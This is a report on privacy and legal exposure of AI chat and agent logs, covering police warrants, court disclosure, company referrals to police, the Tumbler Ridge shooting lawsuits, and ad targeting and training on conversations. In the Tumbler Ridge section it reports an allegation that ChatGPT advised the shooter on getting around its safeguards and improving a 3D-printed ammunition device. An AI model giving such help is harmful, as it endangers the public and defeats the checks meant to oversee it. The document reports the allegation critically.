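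Bystanders also get less notice than passengers, who at least had the chance to read the terms. The choices Waymo offers are mostly in its app's account settings, so they are of little use to someone walking a dog past one of its cars. Some state laws let people ask a company to delete their data, but Waymo would first have to find the dog walker in its footage. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* says that its systems are not designed to use video from the outside cameras to identify individuals. This is good for the dog walker's privacy but makes a deletion request very hard to carry out.

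Blurring faces protects bystanders better than measures they have to request, but it doesn't hide everything. If a robotaxi passed Helen on her way home, her face would be blurred, but the video could still show her coat, the bag from Northgate Clinic and the front door she opened.

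## AI conversations and agent logs in police work and court cases

The wording of a conversation with an AI system can be enough to lead to the person who typed it. Since 2025, police and lawyers have obtained records of these conversations through the courts, and AI companies have reported users to the police on their own initiative. Most of the public cases involve chats, but companies keep agent logs in the same accounts. OpenAI defines user content as text or files that go into or come out of its services, which is broad enough to include those logs.

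### The Maine warrant

In October 2025, a federal court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over data about a ChatGPT user, according to *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025). Agents from ICE's Homeland Security Investigations had been trying since 2019 to identify the person behind at least 15 hidden forums, some of which carried child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*.

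While talking to an undercover agent, a forum administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. Another had produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. Neither prompt was related to the crimes, but hardly any other account would contain both, so together they could identify the administrator's account.

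The DHS agents asked OpenAI for the account holder's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that they sought no identifying information. That is probably a misreading, because *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) quotes the original Forbes list, which includes names and addresses. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

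The agents turned out not to need the chat records to identify the administrator. The administrator had told the undercover agent about living in Germany for seven years, having a father who served in Afghanistan, and being too overweight for a military job. Military recruiters recognized the description, and prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at an American air base in Germany. The case is therefore weak evidence that chat records help identify criminals, although the spreadsheet may have supported the identification.

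Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, thinks this warrant was narrow enough. It covered one account, and the chance of catching the wrong person was small because the agents could describe one specific prompt and two long answers. The worry is how OpenAI might answer a vaguer request. If the company can find the account that asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q, it can presumably also list every account that asked how to get an abortion in Texas. OpenAI requires police to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out such a list, but that is the company's own rule, separate from the constitutional limits on reverse searches.

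Police more often start with a suspect. In January 2026 the FBI got a warrant for the conversations between Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a man accused of harassing a couple. Court Watch reports that the FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. Those prompts were direct evidence of the alleged harassment, whereas the Maine prompts only connected a person to an account.

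### How often police ask

Under the rules that OpenAI (2026) publishes for government agencies, American police need a warrant or its equivalent to get *content*, such as prompts, answers and files, but a subpoena is enough for *non-content* data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. They can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they go to court. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone.

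The table shows the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. The numbers in brackets are the requests after which the company disclosed data.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
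| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests, but only one in ten emergency requests. Officers can make an emergency request without going to a judge, but they have to explain why there is no time to get a warrant. The low rate suggests that OpenAI checks these explanations, though it may also have had no data on some of the people involved.

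The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which does not give the number of disclosures. They total 794 requests in six months, compared with 71 in OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's numbers are much smaller, but it also received seven requests to preserve data on 29 accounts, and police may have since followed some of these with warrants. Both companies report American national security requests only in wide ranges, such as 0 to 249.

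The growth in police requests raises the possibility of function creep, in which supplying evidence becomes part of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI now receives about 30 requests a week through an online portal built for police. The clearest sign that the system had changed would be OpenAI keeping chats longer because police find them useful, and nothing public suggests that it does. The number of requests is also still small for a product that more than a tenth of the world's population uses every week, and far below the number Google receives. Pfefferkorn expects it to keep rising, and sums up the reason as "if you keep it, they will come".

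A warrant for an agent's log could reveal more than a warrant for a chat. Helen's booking agent copied material from her email and her insurer into one log, so a single warrant could produce the referral letter, her family's insurance claims and the appointments she turned down. Without the log, detectives might need separate warrants for her email provider, her insurer and Northgate Clinic to learn about her heart appointment. OpenAI would normally warn Helen before disclosing the log, but its policy does not promise to warn her son or Paul, who also appear in it.

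### Chats as evidence against the people who wrote them

Police and lawyers can often get chats without going through the AI company. They can search a phone, or ask for the chats in *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher because most evidence never becomes public.

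In one of the 12 cases, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their products had harmed his mental health. Defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, and one of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome. But a defendant could use a message like that to suggest that a family is suing for the money, even though the boy was only confused by something his father said.

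In its rules for civil cases, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may refuse to produce an opponent's data if the lawyers haven't first tried to get it from the opponent. Users who are asked directly can object and remove irrelevant material, but they still have to hand over what is relevant. If Helen sued a driver for injuring her back, the driver's lawyers could ask for her agent's log and find that she had refused a physiotherapy appointment because she was going skiing.

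Some conversations are *privileged*, meaning that a person can refuse to reveal them in court. The best-known privilege covers confidential talks with a lawyer about legal advice. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect chats in a similar way (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work through possible defenses and later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents on devices they seized from his home. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose user data, including to the government.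 The separate protection for material that lawyers prepare for a trial did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

The confidentiality part of this reasoning is open to doubt. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, yet people don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. The ruling is easier to defend on the ground that Heppner was not talking to a lawyer or acting on one's instructions. It also leaves open whether a document is still privileged after an agent copies it without the user choosing to share it. For example, if Helen's agent came across a letter from her lawyer while searching for the referral, it might copy the letter into its log.

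### The New York Times logs

The largest disclosure of chats so far came from a copyright lawsuit that did not concern users' behavior. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft and wants to know how often ChatGPT reproduces its articles. The best evidence is the answers users received, some of which users had deleted. In May 2025 a court therefore ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI asked a judge on June 3 to cancel the order, arguing that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to users.

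The legal exception to OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule is broad. In the United States, a company that is being sued must preserve relevant evidence, even if it normally deletes such data and has promised users that it will. A court can punish the company for failing to preserve it. The exception's reach therefore depends on the lawsuit, and a dispute about newspaper articles can suspend deletion for millions of people who have no part in it.

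Suppose Helen deleted a ChatGPT conversation about her heart on June 1, 2025. OpenAI would normally have removed it by July 1, but the court's preservation order required the company to keep it in separate storage, which only a small legal and security team could open. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations*, which OpenAI and the news organizations later agreed to, ended the duty to save new deletions on September 26, 2025. It still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, so Helen's conversation would have survived. If she had written it in France or the United Kingdom, OpenAI would have been free to delete it, because the agreement released logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

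Undeleted chats could also be disclosed. The plaintiffs first wanted 120 million logs, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*, and on November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limited who could see the logs and how they could use them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused in December to reconsider, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk with both safeguards in place.

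The protective order is probably the stronger of the two safeguards. Removing names leaves other details that can identify a writer, as the Maine prompts show. The sentence "my brother drives me to Northgate every Tuesday" contains no name, but Paul would recognize it. The protective order deters lawyers from looking for such clues because anyone who misuses the logs has to answer to the judge.

OpenAI says that 99.99% of the 20 million logs are irrelevant to the case, according to Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025). That would still leave about 2,000 relevant logs, and the newspapers would need the rest to work out how rare copying is. Techdirt's stronger complaint is that nobody notified the users or asked for their views. OpenAI did argue on their behalf, but it also had its own reason to withhold the logs, which could help prove the case against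 it.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if companies like OpenAI really cared about privacy, "they wouldn’t be collecting all this data to begin with." His criticism is fair for data that serves only the company. But many users want their old conversations, and deleting those would have made OpenAI's product worse.

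In July 2026 the Times and other news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, as 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports. A company that deletes chats quickly to protect its users may later have to convince a judge that it wasn't hiding evidence.

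### From automated flag to police referral

An AI company can also contact the police itself, without an outside request for the data. OpenAI says it uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behavior and that staff can then review them. If the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police.

The human review matters because real threats are rare. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 100 of these come from people who will go on to attack somebody. Software that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would send reviewers about 10,090 conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred would be a real threat, and reviewers would have to tell the real threats from crime fiction and bad jokes without meeting the writers.

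Some referrals work well. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI told the local police, who identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages. The user pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. The case was stronger than one based on chats alone because the police could check the chats against the anonymous messages.

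A second Florida case is harder to judge. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors filed a felony charge against a woman on September 30, 2026, over messages she had written to Claude. According to the arrest report, she wrote on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and said the next day that she had a new gun. The report also states that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and that a review team examined them because of their severity and reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

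Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed this sequence. The investigators' account is plausible because Anthropic's published documents describe automated detection followed by human review. But those documents do not show which system flagged this woman's messages, how much of her history the reviewers read, or which of the company's rules they applied.

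The choice of rule matters because Anthropic's policies set different thresholds. One lets the company give the authorities user data without legal process in an emergency, if it believes someone faces imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The wider wording could cover a plan to slash a neighbor's tires next month. A threat to shoot up a sheriff's office would probably meet either test. A user who reads only one of the policies could misjudge what the company might report.

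The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting that a person sends in a way that lets somebody else see them. A paper diary in a drawer would not normally qualify, but a prosecutor could argue that a message to Claude does, because Anthropic's staff can read it. If a court accepted this, the company's safety review would have both revealed the threat and helped to make writing it a crime. The defense could reply that the woman did not know anyone would read it.

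Neither company's figures show how common such referrals are. The "emergency requests" in their reports count only the times that police approached the company. OpenAI does publish the number of reports of child sexual abuse material it makes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, and it made 126,597 in the first half of 2026. A similar count of threat referrals, with the number that led to an arrest, would show whether the threshold for referral was falling over time.

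### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to call the police and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

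Banning Van Rootselaar protected OpenAI's service for a short time but did not alert anyone near her, which is why a company's own penalties are a poor substitute for a referral. It is much less certain that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. They would have received a report about violent writing eight months before the attack, and their options would have depended on what they already knew about her and whether she had access to guns.

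Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the shooting by early September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around its safeguards and improve an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

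OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers suggest that the model often responded properly, but their value to OpenAI's defense is limited because each refusal was also a sign that something was wrong with the user. The company has also argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

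Both sides rely on the chats, but OpenAI tried to keep them sealed. It cited privacy law in British Columbia, the police investigation, and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies may disclose users' communications. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on December 3, 2026. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that the media had already published many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons and, according to IT之家, some material about living people.

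The redactions for living people matter because a user's chats can contain intimate details about relatives and classmates who never had a chance to object. Corley did not give the shooter the same protection. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT answered a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The public has a strong interest in this log because it is the best record of how the company's product behaved.

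Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) had argued in the spring that it does, because prompts and answers are electronic communications even though there is no human at the other end. The federal agent who applied for the Maine warrant also cited the Act. Corley's ruling doesn't settle the question, because it rests on OpenAI's failure to make its case. If later courts decide that the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI's insistence on a warrant would depend much more on its own policy. xAI's policy is already looser and lists a subpoena as one acceptable form of legal process.

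### Should companies have to warn the police?

American law generally does not require people to warn others about a danger they did not create, but psychotherapists are an exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it has no such duty. It has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

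OpenAI differs from a therapist in ways that support both sides of the argument. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and usually treats a few dozen people at a time. OpenAI has none of these advantages, but it already searches conversations for threats, and its employees had read enough of Van Rootselaar's conversations to discuss calling the police. The case for a duty is therefore strongest after a human reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible, because the company then has information that the potential victims lack and can pass it on with little effort.

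The *Tarasoff* rule also depends on an identifiable victim. The ex-girlfriend in Palm Beach County was one, and the staff of the Lee County Sheriff's Office were too, in a looser sense. IT之家's summary of the messages that led to Van Rootselaar's ban mentions no named target, so a duty limited to named victims might not have covered her. A duty broad enough to cover her could also cover many people who write about violence and never hurt anyone.

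Those people are the main reason for caution. Someone with violent thoughts may type them into a chatbot because they cannot tell anyone else, and ChatGPT's 500 recommendations of professional help could only help while Van Rootselaar kept talking to it. If users come to see an assistant as an informant, the most troubled may stop confiding in it or move to one that nobody monitors. Van Rootselaar said she would switch to other AI tools when newer versions of ChatGPT became more restrictive, and OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%. A police visit also carries risks, particularly for someone who is mentally ill and owns a gun.

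Legal liability would push reviewers toward reporting. A company that failed to report a user who later killed someone could face dozens of lawsuits, while a company that reported a harmless novelist would probably face none. The safest policy would be to report almost everything, and the police would then have to sort through thousands of weak tips to find the serious ones. Any duty to report would need to protect companies that reasonably decided not to call the police, as well as those that called.

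The scanning itself is also at risk of function creep, since the same software could look for other things. Pfefferkorn asks how OpenAI would respond to official demands about abortion, gender-affirming care or immigration status. The companies already run monitoring systems, so a government that wanted such reports would not need to build one.

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. The same rule for threats would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already reviewed the messages, without forcing every company to scan. A company could avoid the duty by not looking. That may matter less for most large AI companies, which have other reasons to look, including their reputations, than for small companies that compete on privacy.

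A sensible rule on reporting users' threats to police would apply only to credible threats of death or serious injury that a person has reviewed. It would let the AI company send police the threatening messages and the user's identity, but require a warrant for the rest of the account. Without that limit, a single alarming message could give police access to years of private conversations.

The limit matters more for agents because much of what they take in was written by someone other than the user. If Paul once emailed Helen that he could kill his landlord, her AI booking agent might open the email while looking for the referral and copy it into its log. Safety software would then check the words of a man who had never used the service, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to report him.

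## AI interaction data used for advertising, training and staff monitoring

An AI company can put its users' conversations to a new commercial use without sending them to anyone else, whereas reporting a threat means sending information to the police. It edits its terms to allow the use, turns it on by default, and connects the system that stores the chats to another of its own, such as the one that chooses advertisements. General Motors's sales of driving data left contracts and payments that investigators could later obtain, but an internal connection often leaves no public trace except a few changed sentences in a privacy policy.

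The default matters because many people never change it. Suppose one user in ten changes the setting. The company then gets the chats of 90% of its users if the new use is on by default, but only 10% if it is off by default, even though the users' opinions are the same.

### Meta AI and the ads on Facebook and Instagram

At the start of October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to help choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, the company's assistant. The change took effect on December 16 and covers typed and spoken conversations. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

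TechCrunch reported that the change also covered data from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, including voice recordings and the pictures and videos that Meta AI analyzes for the wearer. Someone who asks the glasses about a plant in a friend's garden could therefore give Meta a picture of the friend's house.

Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, recorded the new wording. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Facebook will record prompts, answers, feedback and the actions that people ask the AI to take, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user. If Paul asks Meta AI to suggest a birthday present for Helen and mentions that she has just changed jobs, Facebook can keep that as information about Helen. Instagram's policy contains the same clause, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise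 experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

Meta promises not to choose ads from conversations about a person's health, politics, religion, philosophy, ethnicity or race, sexual orientation, or membership of a trade union. The list doesn't include debt, divorce or job loss. Meta mentions only ads in this promise, although the policy change also covers posts and reels. Software also has to decide which conversations fall under each topic. A question about an irregular heartbeat is plainly about health, but the software might classify a request for very low-salt soup recipes as cooking.

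Meta users can adjust their ad preferences, but MacRumors (2025) pointed out that the only way to keep AI conversations out of ad targeting is not to use Meta AI. Meta combines the data only across accounts that a user has put in the same Accounts Center, so someone who has left WhatsApp out can talk to Meta AI there without affecting their ads on Instagram.

Meta did not use conversations from before December 16 for advertising, so people's old chats were not subject to rules they had never seen. It also left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta gave no reason in its announcement, saying only that it hoped to offer the feature everywhere soon, but stricter privacy law is the most likely explanation.

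### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The labeled ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. Subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu do not see ads.

OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that the ad system selects ads based on the current conversation, each ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about when the ad is relevant. If several ads qualify, the system weighs relevance against how much each advertiser has bid. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation. Suppose Helen asks about sofas, then mentions that she is moving and has $600 to spend. The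 ad system could use all of this, whereas a search engine would have only the words she typed into it.

Ads depend on the current chat even when personalization is off. When it is on, the system can also draw on past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. A separate switch controls whether ads can use past chats and memory. Users can delete their ad data, which takes up to 30 days to disappear from OpenAI's servers. Temporary chats show no ads.

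OpenAI's guide gives no cut-off date like Meta's. If a user told ChatGPT in 2024 that they wanted a baby or hated their job, that conversation could affect the ads they see in 2026, even though ChatGPT carried no advertising when they had it. This difference between the two companies favors Meta most clearly.

The companies also handle sensitive subjects differently. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, while Meta's rule limits which conversations it may use. OpenAI's rule would keep an ad off Helen's chat about her heart, but it doesn't settle whether that chat could influence the ad she sees a week later, when she asks about holidays.

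OpenAI does not show ads to minors, and it identifies their accounts partly with software. The software considers how long an account has existed, the usual hours of use and the general topics the person discusses. Excluding teenagers from advertising therefore requires OpenAI to build a small profile of adult users too.

The range of material is wider for an agent. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) counts data from connected services as user content, so the emails that Helen's booking agent opens would qualify. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists user content among the data it may use for personalized ads. Neither document shows that the ad system reads emails, and the user guide mentions only "select signals" from a person's use of ChatGPT. But the policies are worded broadly enough that OpenAI could probably start using emails for ads without editing them again.

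### Later additions in 2026

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) called the first ads "harmless enough" but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats, objectives and buying models. OpenAI has since done so. The table draws on OpenAI's posts, including *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

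| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April 30 | A new US privacy policy allows OpenAI to share identifiers with marketing partners |
| May | Businesses can buy ads themselves through Ads Manager |
| By July | Advertisers can upload lists of people to target or exclude |
| August 31 | Self-service buying opens in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa |
| October 5 | OpenAI expands its tools and partnerships for measuring the effect of ads |
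| October 21 | Ads are available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns |

The April change concerns ads for OpenAI's own products on other companies' sites. OpenAI shares a browser's cookie ID, an IP address, or a hashed email address or phone number. A hash function turns text into a fixed string of characters. OpenAI does not share conversations or uploaded files. It says these identifiers don't show a person's real-life identity. That is true of the hashed string by itself, but a social network that already has Helen's email address can hash it the same way, get the same string and know that the record is hers. OpenAI shares the identifiers to allow this matching.

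An automated comparison of policy versions by ConductAtlas (2026), not checked by a person, found that OpenAI's previous policy ruled out "targeted advertising". The new policy, as quoted by PPC Land, allows "targeted advertising" unless the user objects. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls this a departure from the promise never to sell users' data. That goes too far, since EMARKETER concedes that the policy does not authorize sales. Users can opt out under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy, which is separate from the ad controls.

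Advertisers can also send customer data to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, a shop can upload its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. At least 25,000 people must match before the shop can aim ads at them, and it can't see who matched. OpenAI later dropped the minimum for lists of people who shouldn't see the ads. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) thinks most users probably don't know about this kind of targeting.

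The most detailed outside evidence is a security researcher's traffic analysis, *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026). It found that ChatGPT sets a cookie with an identifier that OpenAI ties to the user's account. Advertisers install OpenAI code on their own sites. When the user opens a page on one of those sites, the code sends OpenAI the identifier and details of the page, such as the product the user is looking at. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and had seen the code of 936 advertisers across 1,029 web addresses.

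The analysis shows that OpenAI can connect the visit to Helen's account, but not what it then does with the connection. The captured data also included a consent setting, so the link may not exist for people who refused consent. OpenAI tells users that it chooses ads "using information that stays within ChatGPT", but customer lists and shop visits come from outside ChatGPT.

### Promises and technical limits

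Some of OpenAI's promises depend on how its ad system works. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that partners such as Adobe and Criteo handle budgets, bids and designs, while OpenAI's own system decides which ad appears where. Advertisers cannot read the chats because they never receive them, and OpenAI gives them only totals such as views and clicks.

Clicking on an ad can still reveal what a user was discussing. Suppose a moving company writes an ad for people leaving a partner, and OpenAI shows it mostly in conversations about breakups. When Helen clicks on it, the company can tell which ad brought her to its website, and so roughly what she was discussing. If she then enters her name to get a quote, the company can connect her name to that topic. OpenAI hasn't broken its promise, because Helen gave her name herself.

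Other promises depend entirely on the company keeping them. OpenAI's ad system can use past chats, and does so for people who allow it. Users who turn this off rely on the setting working, and nothing in the design prevents OpenAI from changing what it does. Meta likewise holds the health conversations it promises to leave out of advertising, and has to recognize them to exclude them.

Outsiders can only partly test how advertising affects what ChatGPT shows its users. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether ChatGPT's answers have been subtly altered to favor a product, because they can't see the training data. That is true of an individual user, but researchers can learn more by setting up many accounts and comparing what each one gets. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes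 a study of this kind, in which simulated accounts modeled on lower-income neighborhoods were more likely to receive ads. The researchers could not explain why. The conversations on those accounts may have been different, or advertisers may have targeted the accounts differently.

### Training on conversations

Training a model on conversations is a secondary use of them, even when the user sees nothing change. The user wrote to get an answer, and the company also uses the text to improve its next model. It turns stored chats into examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts them better. Unlike advertising, training doesn't target the person who wrote the chat, but it is harder to undo because deleting the chat does not remove its influence from a finished model.

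Until 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats unless the user had sent feedback or its safety systems had flagged the conversation. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. Existing users had until October 8 to decide. The change did not apply to business customers, schools, governments or developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

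According to The Verge, existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch for training that Anthropic had already set to "on". Unlike Meta, Anthropic did ask users. But anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training, and the company cannot distinguish them from users who read the notice and approved.

Anthropic limited the change to new chats and old ones that users reopened, and said it would not use deleted conversations in future training. Users can change the setting later, but this doesn't remove their chats from training that has already begun.

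The longer retention may matter more to some users than the training. Anthropic extended the period from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. It explained that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that older data helps its software recognize misuse. The development time is a better reason to keep data for two years than for five. People who allow training have also, probably without noticing, let Anthropic keep up to five years of chats that could be obtained with a warrant or subpoena.

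Anthropic was joining a common practice of training on users' chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found that all six appeared to do this. OpenAI, like Anthropic, lets users opt out.

People mentioned in someone else's conversation with an AI have no setting to control whether their information is used for training. If Helen leaves training on and asks Claude how to support Paul after his diagnosis, her setting allows the medical information she shares about him to be used.

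### The companies' reasons and the users' choices

OpenAI's main reason for ads is that they fund free access. This is a serious argument, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and many of them could not or would not pay. By August 31, 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per weekly user. The amount per person who saw ads was higher, because many users were in countries without ads or on plans that exempt them.

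But the argument supports advertising in general better than it supports the use of old conversations. OpenAI also sells ads in Europe, where personalized ads were not available at first and OpenAI advised advertisers to avoid customer lists in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes ads based on the current topic, rough location and device type, with users asked to opt in before any further personalization. OpenAI could offer the same arrangement in the United States, where personalization is on unless users turn it off. It would probably earn less per ad, but it has not published how much less.

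Free ChatGPT users can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages and no image generation or deep research. This gives them more choice than Meta does. Opting out is easiest for people who use ChatGPT lightly, but those who rely on it for schoolwork or job applications and can't afford Plus lose the most by doing it.

Meta argues that people expect what they do on its apps to shape what they see, and it compares chatting about hiking to liking a page about hiking. The comparison is weak because people know that a like sends a signal to a social network, while their conversations with an assistant include explanations and doubts that they would not post. Meta began notifying users by email and in its apps on October 7, ten weeks before the change. But it offered no opt-out, so even well-informed users could only stop talking to the assistant or talk to it more carefully.

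OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it published no figures. Dismissal rates also indicate little about what users think of the data behind an ad, since someone can ignore a mattress ad without knowing that last month's conversation about back pain might have helped select it. A better measure would be how many people turn personalization off after being told plainly which old chat led to the ad.

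Research on how people understand these uses is thinner. For *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The participants traded privacy for usefulness and convenience, often with mistaken ideas of how the systems worked, and the design of the products made it harder for them to protect themselves. At one time, ChatGPT users who refused training also lost their chat history. The study is too small to show how common these misunderstandings are, and it predates ads in ChatGPT, but it casts doubt on the idea that people who leave a default setting unchanged have approved of it.

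### Employers and workplace assistants

A business account has no ads, and OpenAI's consumer privacy policies, including their clauses on training, do not cover the content it processes for business customers. But OpenAI warns that the administrators of an Enterprise or business account may "access and control" a member's account, including its content. OpenAI may also tell an employer that somebody has opened a ChatGPT account with a work email address, so the employer could learn of an account that an employee opened to ask private questions.

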